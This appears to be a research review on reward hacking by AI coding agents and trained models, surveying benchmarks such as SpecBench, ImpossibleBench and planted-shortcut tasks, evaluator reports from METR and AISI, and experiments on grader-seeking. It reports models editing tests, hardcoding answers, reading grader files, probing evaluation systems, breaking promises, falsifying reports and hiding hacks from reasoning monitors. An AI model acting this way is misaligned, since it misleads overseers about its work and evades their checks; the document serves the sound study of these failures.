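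Better measurement also helps, although Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that adding comparisons alone brings slow progress. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's scores led to overoptimization within 200 training steps, even after updates. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining utility by regularly changing which attributes the proxy includes, as long as the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

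Designers can also check some responses with a more reliable measure. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score in randomly chosen cases and added a penalty when the proxy score was much too high. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. They also tried checking only responses that one proxy scored much higher than another did. Slightly more responses than expected then fell just below the threshold for a check, which they consider a first sign that models were learning to avoid checks.

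## How often AI models meet the test but miss the purpose

Programmers check software by running tests, and they often give the same tests to the AI systems that write it. A program can pass these tests without doing its job, so programming has become the main place to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the target. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers set different tasks and count different things.

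### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a program that reads a simple data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version. The largest was the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. Each task came with a written description and a set of visible tests that the agent could use as it worked, each checking a single feature. Zhao and colleagues then ran hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The description also calls for these combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

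$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

In about 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gaps were about 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Models that did better on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.

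In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it selected programs only by their visible scores. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written separate pieces of code that worked alone but not together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

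Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes have the same result. Suppose an honest programmer gets each feature right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The program will pass 95% of the tests of single features but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the tests that combine five, a gap of about 18 points without any hacking. For a better programmer who gets each feature right 98% of the time, the gap would be only about 8 points. Both main trends in SpecBench could therefore be partly due to honest mistakes, since larger programs have more features to combine and stronger models make fewer mistakes.

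The gap still shows how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. To find out how often agents hack, researchers need tasks on which an agent that hacks gets a different result from one that can't solve them.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. One version of each task has a single test that expects the wrong answer, and the other has two tests that contradict each other. The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. A model that follows these instructions should therefore score zero, however capable it is.

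There were 349 tasks based on real software projects and 103 shorter problems, each in both versions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks when one test was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter problems when one test was wrong. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from all others.

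A model that passes one of these tasks has almost always violated the instructions, but not necessarily on purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 once followed a wrong test, saying that the program should stay compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Even when they hid the tests from the models, a few programs passed, mostly because the models had written them to handle unexpected inputs.

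Impossible tasks also can't show how often a model takes a shortcut when it could have done the work. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that such artificial tasks measure how models respond to bad specifications, not to real challenges. It reports that models also hack when problems are realistic and difficult but possible. In its tasks, models had to make existing code run faster.

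### Shortcuts planted in advance

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted a shortcut in each of 89 solvable tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They left the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder where the agent could find them. Monitoring software recorded whenever the agent opened these files, so nobody had to infer cheating from its behavior. Five models from 2026 tried each task under five sets of instructions, and 2,183 of the 2,225 runs finished. With no instruction about shortcuts, the models opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs.

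These figures are lower bounds on all hacking, because the software detects only the planted shortcuts. However, they may include some harmless browsing, since opening a file counts whether or not the agent uses what it finds. According to the paper, a notice in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the notice printed in the appendix only explains what the files are for. On one task, Claude Opus 5 opened the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the work without them.

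Roth and colleagues also ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, the models hacked 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, each model hacked at most 2% of its 100 samples. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted files but the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

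### Comparing models with different training

Comparing two models that share a starting point but differ in later training gives some evidence about what causes hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault through a company's records. Each task had an honest solution, but an agent could also skip steps, use files meant for the grader or change how its work was measured. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. A program checked the record of each run for shortcuts, and the exploit rate is the share of separately scored steps or chains that contained at least one. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs, and found that the program had been wrong about three of the flagged runs and none of the others.

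The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same design and initial training. V3 then learned mostly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, and the difference was similar in all four types of task. Thaman points out that the later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

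*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports four comparisons of this kind across eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one setting, a customer service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the non-coding settings, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

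The increase for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, was 56%, whereas Thaman's two rates differ by a factor of 23. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Some of the effect may reflect capability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated setting to exploit it.

Researchers who train the models themselves can be more certain about the cause. Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the puzzle or its test, but a separate check always showed whether they had solved the original puzzle. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning to pass the editable test, two learned to hack it.

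Khalifa and colleagues then gave the other models preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks that the stronger model had produced unprompted. After the same reinforcement learning as before, one model hacked 96% of the puzzles, but another of similar size still hacked almost none. The first model also hacked more often on ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI monitor classified 3% as hacks before any of this training and 38% after it.

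*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compares a visible reward with a hidden score in small grid worlds described in text. In one world, a boat should complete laps of a track, but it is rewarded for crossing arrows in the right direction, so it can collect reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Before training, small language models did badly on both measures. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0, where the maximum hidden score is about 50. In a similar world, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

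Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without further training. These results are harder to interpret because the prompts didn't state the goal, so a low hidden score could mean that a model had guessed the goal wrong. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, although another model scored 48 without being told. High scores could also mislead. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may switch it off, one model got a very high hidden score because it had mistaken the tile for something to collect.

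### What evaluators have found in practice

Organizations that test new models for dangerous capabilities also find hacking, usually in tests that weren't designed to provoke it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on the second, RE-Bench, where o3 hacked one task in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though these tasks may also have been harder.

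METR used different methods to find the hacks in each set. For HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. For RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, both found the same two hacks, but the AI reviewer found two that the search for high scores missed, and that search found one that the AI reviewer missed. Both rates could therefore be too low. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial reason to score well, yet METR knew of only one case in which a person had hacked a task as the models did.

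The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its own tests of cybersecurity skills, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules forbid it. Every model in the review attempted to cheat in some runs. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned cheating in their written reasoning.

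In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in 2026. AISI staff read the records of their own tests before AISI publishes estimates of what a model can do.

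AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Monitors can miss many cases. On Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, where they knew which runs involved cheating, AI monitors caught 86–89% of those runs on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger project tasks.

Evaluators also disagree about what to look for. NIST, the US standards agency, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This makes sense when measuring a capability, because an unintended solution makes the measurement wrong either way. NIST's category is broader than AISI's, and much broader than deliberate cheating.

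### Do more capable models hack more?

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend. These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. In SpecBench, every failed hidden test adds to the gap, and stronger models fail fewer. In ImpossibleBench, a model needs some skill to pass tests that contradict the task, so a weak model can try to cheat, fail, and score close to zero.

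The choice of denominator can also change which model appears to hack more. Suppose a strong model passes the visible tests in 80 of 100 attempts, 8 of them by hacking, and a weak model passes in 20 of 100, 4 of them by hacking. The strong model hacks in 8% of all attempts and the weak one in 4%, but as a share of passes, the rates are 10% and 20%. Khalifa and colleagues divide by passes because otherwise a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of 0%.

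Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that left the same shortcuts available, and all 13 models exploited them more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. In the linked tasks, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first where the agent could not check its own work. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder ones.

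A likely explanation is that difficulty makes the shortcut more attractive when an honest solution exists, but only makes cheating harder when none does. If so, a more capable model may hack less on a fixed set of solvable tasks because it finds them easier. It could still hack just as often on the harder work people would give it.

Training can affect how often a model cheats more than capability does. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks, with 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% and o3 had one of 11.8%. On ImpossibleBench, newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI likewise concludes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

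Giving the same model more time to think has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six exploited their instructions more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate.

### Instructions that lower the rate

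Roth and colleagues tested how much it helps to warn a model. Their instructions ranged from a general request to avoid unintended solutions to an order not to read the folder with the planted files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened these files:

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
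|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For the first four models, the general request roughly halved the rate, and more specific instructions brought it close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general request, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic condition, because designers usually don't know which shortcuts exist and so can't name them.

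METR had less success with o3. On one task that o3 often hacked, telling it to solve the task as intended or telling it not to cheat made almost no difference in 20 runs per instruction. It also hacked 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences.

Telling a model what to do instead of cheating may work better than only prohibiting cheating. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of the short problems with contradictory tests when the prompt told it to follow the description and not to modify the tests. The rate fell to 1% when a stricter prompt also told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the project tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but giving it a formal way to stop and call for a human reduced the rate to 9%. This option helped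 Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Similarly, when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip an impossible task, exploitation fell greatly among models from OpenAI and xAI but changed little or rose slightly among others.

### Changes to the environment and the training

Designers can also remove the shortcuts. Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the grading process and checked each step separately. The exploit rate across all the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Allowing the models to read but not edit the tests avoided this loss. It stopped models that cheated by editing tests, but not those that wrote special code for the tested cases.

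A secure environment can stop a shortcut from working, but models may still try it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each, in an environment where the solution was not available. Nearly all the models still searched for it.

Adding more visible tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see some tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can build what the tests check but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for it.

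Khalifa and colleagues changed the training instead. When they removed the hacks from the worked solutions, the model that had hacked 96% of the puzzles hacked almost none and solved about 78%, the best result of any method they tried. This required checking every solution against the true answer, which is easy for arithmetic but may be impossible for the goals people most need a proxy for. A penalty for tampering requires only a record of which files the model changed. The largest penalty also reduced hacking on ordinary programming problems from 38% to 15%. Forbidding tampering in the prompt during training suppressed hacking too, but with the strictest wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

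Penalties are riskier when detection depends on judgement. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor can't see. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program, then fixing them.

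## Whether trained models aim at the proxy or at the target

A model that stops hacking once a monitor penalizes it may have learned to do the task as intended, or it may have learned what the monitor can detect. If the monitor catches every hack, both possibilities lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that instead does what its users or developers want will produce the same outputs as a reward-seeking model whenever the grader rewards exactly that. Training then cannot penalize one without penalizing the other, which is how goal misgeneralization can arise.

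A test can distinguish a model that aims at the proxy from one that aims at the target only if the proxy and the target favor different actions, as in the example of the two kinds of spacecraft customer and the photograph of the plaque. The model must also believe that they favor different actions.

Clarifying the instructions doesn't show whether a model aims at the proxy or at the target. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess in what the prompt described as an evaluation of "your ability". It used a chess engine in all 20 runs without disclosing this. When Hoang defined the model's ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs. Hoang suggests that the model may have misread the original request. That is plausible, but a reward-seeking model would have stopped too, because it could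 also infer from the definition what the evaluator would accept.

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt causes a similar problem. When Højmark and colleagues did this, some models recognized that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, instead change a model's beliefs through further training. They train it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference. Most of the preferences concern points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better for the task.

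The first version of the experiment described only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share it.

They therefore train two copies of each model. One learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use double quotation marks, the main measure is

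$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model's behavior follows the grader. The logarithms put common and rare behaviors on the same scale, so a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% both count as about 1.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

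### How o3 changed during training

They then applied the method to four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement learning run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released.

On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model became more likely to side with the grader during the run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The model's leanings changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the increase arose simply because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

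A second experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
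|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. An evaluator who tested both checkpoints only under the belief in the second column would conclude instead that training had improved the model's honesty, because the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one there. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in a task where it could falsify reports to a regulator.

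Models that had learned to hack tests showed the same sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues examined two such models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks. On one point of style, the gpt-oss-120b hacker shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, another open model, with an average shift of 15 points for the hacker and 2 for the original.

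The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, so a model that shows no effect might lack the tendency or might not have absorbed the beliefs. The extra training could also have changed the model in other ways, although the documents never showed any behavior to copy. More capable models might recognize the beliefs as planted. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

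### Knowing what the evaluator will accept

Beigi and colleagues questioned a model throughout its training on flawed tests and found that it formed beliefs about its evaluator before it began sustained hacking. They call acquiring these beliefs "proxy reward internalization". The model's answers passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting what the tests would accept at step 47, and for describing exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking began only around step 164.

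This knowledge helped predict hacking before it was common. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, those that showed little of the knowledge hacked in 5% of attempts 20 steps later, while those that showed a lot of it hacked in 37%.

When the model was asked at step 40 about its hacks, programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem, it argued in 82% of cases that they were correct. By step 200, it did so in 14% of cases and acknowledged in 74% that they were wrong. Some early hacking may therefore have come from confusion about the target, whereas the later model could tell the target from the proxy.

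A model can distinguish the proxy from the target without preferring the proxy. Under the complete tests, the model largely stopped hacking but still knew the exploits. That knowledge faded only under random rewards. When the flawed tests came back, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In other runs, the researchers blocked two of the three known exploits, and the model switched to the third. Its descriptions of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use the exploit more.

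A model can also represent its evaluator without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training, so the model must have been using that representation.

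### Reward and knowledge of the hidden state

An agent that aims at a target needs to keep track of it, but its reward alone may not show whether it is doing so. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures reward and tracking separately in small neural networks. Each network tries to steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that updates its state with every symbol it receives. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The network chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and it earns a reward of 1 if the final count is even. It sees every symbol, so it has all the information it needs, but it has to compute and remember the state itself.

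Because Allchin knows how each automaton works, the best possible result is easy to calculate. An agent that keeps count can always win when it chooses the last symbol, and otherwise wins half the time, which gives

$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$$

Random play wins half the time, or two-thirds as often. The second measurement is how well a probe can read the automaton's true state from the network's activations.

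Allchin trained networks on 153 randomly generated automata. On 106 of them, the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state, although networks of the same kind could learn the state when trained on it directly. Failure was more common when no symbol ever led two different states to the same next state (86 of 103 automata, compared with 20 of the other 50), because the agent then has to keep track of the whole sequence.

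Agents rarely earned high reward without knowledge of the state. They earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 failures, and most did much worse. Agents also sometimes did poorly when the probe could read the state well. In a task where the sequence had to end in "1000", they earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

A state may not guide the agent's choices even if a probe can read it. In a similar task, Allchin altered the represented state inside five trained networks. In three of them, the agent's choices changed to fit the new state more often than they did after a random alteration, but in the other two they did not.

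These rewards depended on the true state, so there was no flawed test to exploit, and the tasks were much simpler than most tasks people give language models. A preliminary trial with language models also found no case of high reward without tracking the state. The experiments show why researchers have to measure directly whether an agent tracks its target, but for these reasons they don't show that successful agents usually take shortcuts.

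### How hacking spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to hack programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. They first taught it about possible hacks, partly through invented documents like those in the o3 experiments. They then trained it on programming tasks where the hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. The model went on to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage.

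When the training prompt described hacking as permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. Training rewarded the same behavior with and without permission, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. A natural explanation is that a model that hacks against its developers' wishes learns to defy them in general, while one that has permission learns only to hack. Højmark and colleagues call the technique a partial remedy because it can still leave models with undesirable behavior in other situations.

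Beigi and colleagues found that, across checkpoints, the model's knowledge of exploits accounted for 77% of the variation in how often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Exploit knowledge and misaligned answers both increased during training, so the correlation could reflect a shared trend, although the knowledge began to increase about 45 steps earlier.

Learning to hack does not always lead to wider misbehavior. When AISI repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models, the models learned to hack consistently, but wider misbehavior appeared only in some models and runs. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 also learned to hack often through reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about hacking, and showed essentially no broader misbehavior, even when instructions called hacking evil. The choice of model, the planted documents and the variety of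 hacks could each explain the difference.

### Written reasoning is also a proxy

Researchers often look for a model's aims in the reasoning it writes before acting. But this reasoning is observable, and training can change it without changing the behavior it is supposed to reveal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google used to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

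Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61% during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have openly mentioned 89 and kept silent about 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a decline of about 10%, while the number of silent hacks had quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the shift towards silent hacks.

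This affects how to read the other experiments. When the late o3 checkpoint writes that it will break its promise because the grader wants the task finished, that is good evidence of what it is doing. When a model doesn't mention its grader, that is much weaker evidence that it isn't thinking about the grader, especially if training has penalized such thoughts. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs avoids this difficulty because it measures what they do.

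### Habits without a goal

A model may have no goal about reward. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can act in ways that reliably earn reward without representing reward. For example, it might mark difficult tests to be skipped out of habit, because this worked in training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, whether or not the model aims at reward. If a model is only a collection of such habits, it may not aim at either the proxy or the target.

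The gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 versions that hacked without wider misbehavior fit this reading fairly well. They had learned many tricks and sometimes invented new ones, but in unfamiliar settings they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In one setting, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward, but it seldom looked. A model that strongly wanted reward would have had good reason to search, although a less capable model might want reward and still search badly.

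Specific habits cannot easily explain the results of Højmark and colleagues. The documents about programming style never mentioned the hacks that the models had learned. A model that had learned only to skip tests would have no reason to switch to double quotation marks after reading that a grader favors them. The late o3 checkpoint and the gpt-oss-120b hacker seem to have acquired a broader readiness to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. The evidence is much weaker for Kimi K2.5, which shifted by only 15 points.

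This readiness could itself be a habit, and it may appear only in settings that resemble training. Doing what the grader is known to reward takes much less initiative than finding out what it rewards or interfering with how it works. The experiments support the claim that some models do what the grader is known to reward, but they don't establish that any model values reward as an end in itself.

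When developers fix a flawed test, a model that learned only a particular trick loses its advantage, but a model that tracks the evaluator can look for another flaw. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model moved to the remaining exploit, but it was still being trained, so the new rewards could have built a new habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help distinguish these explanations.
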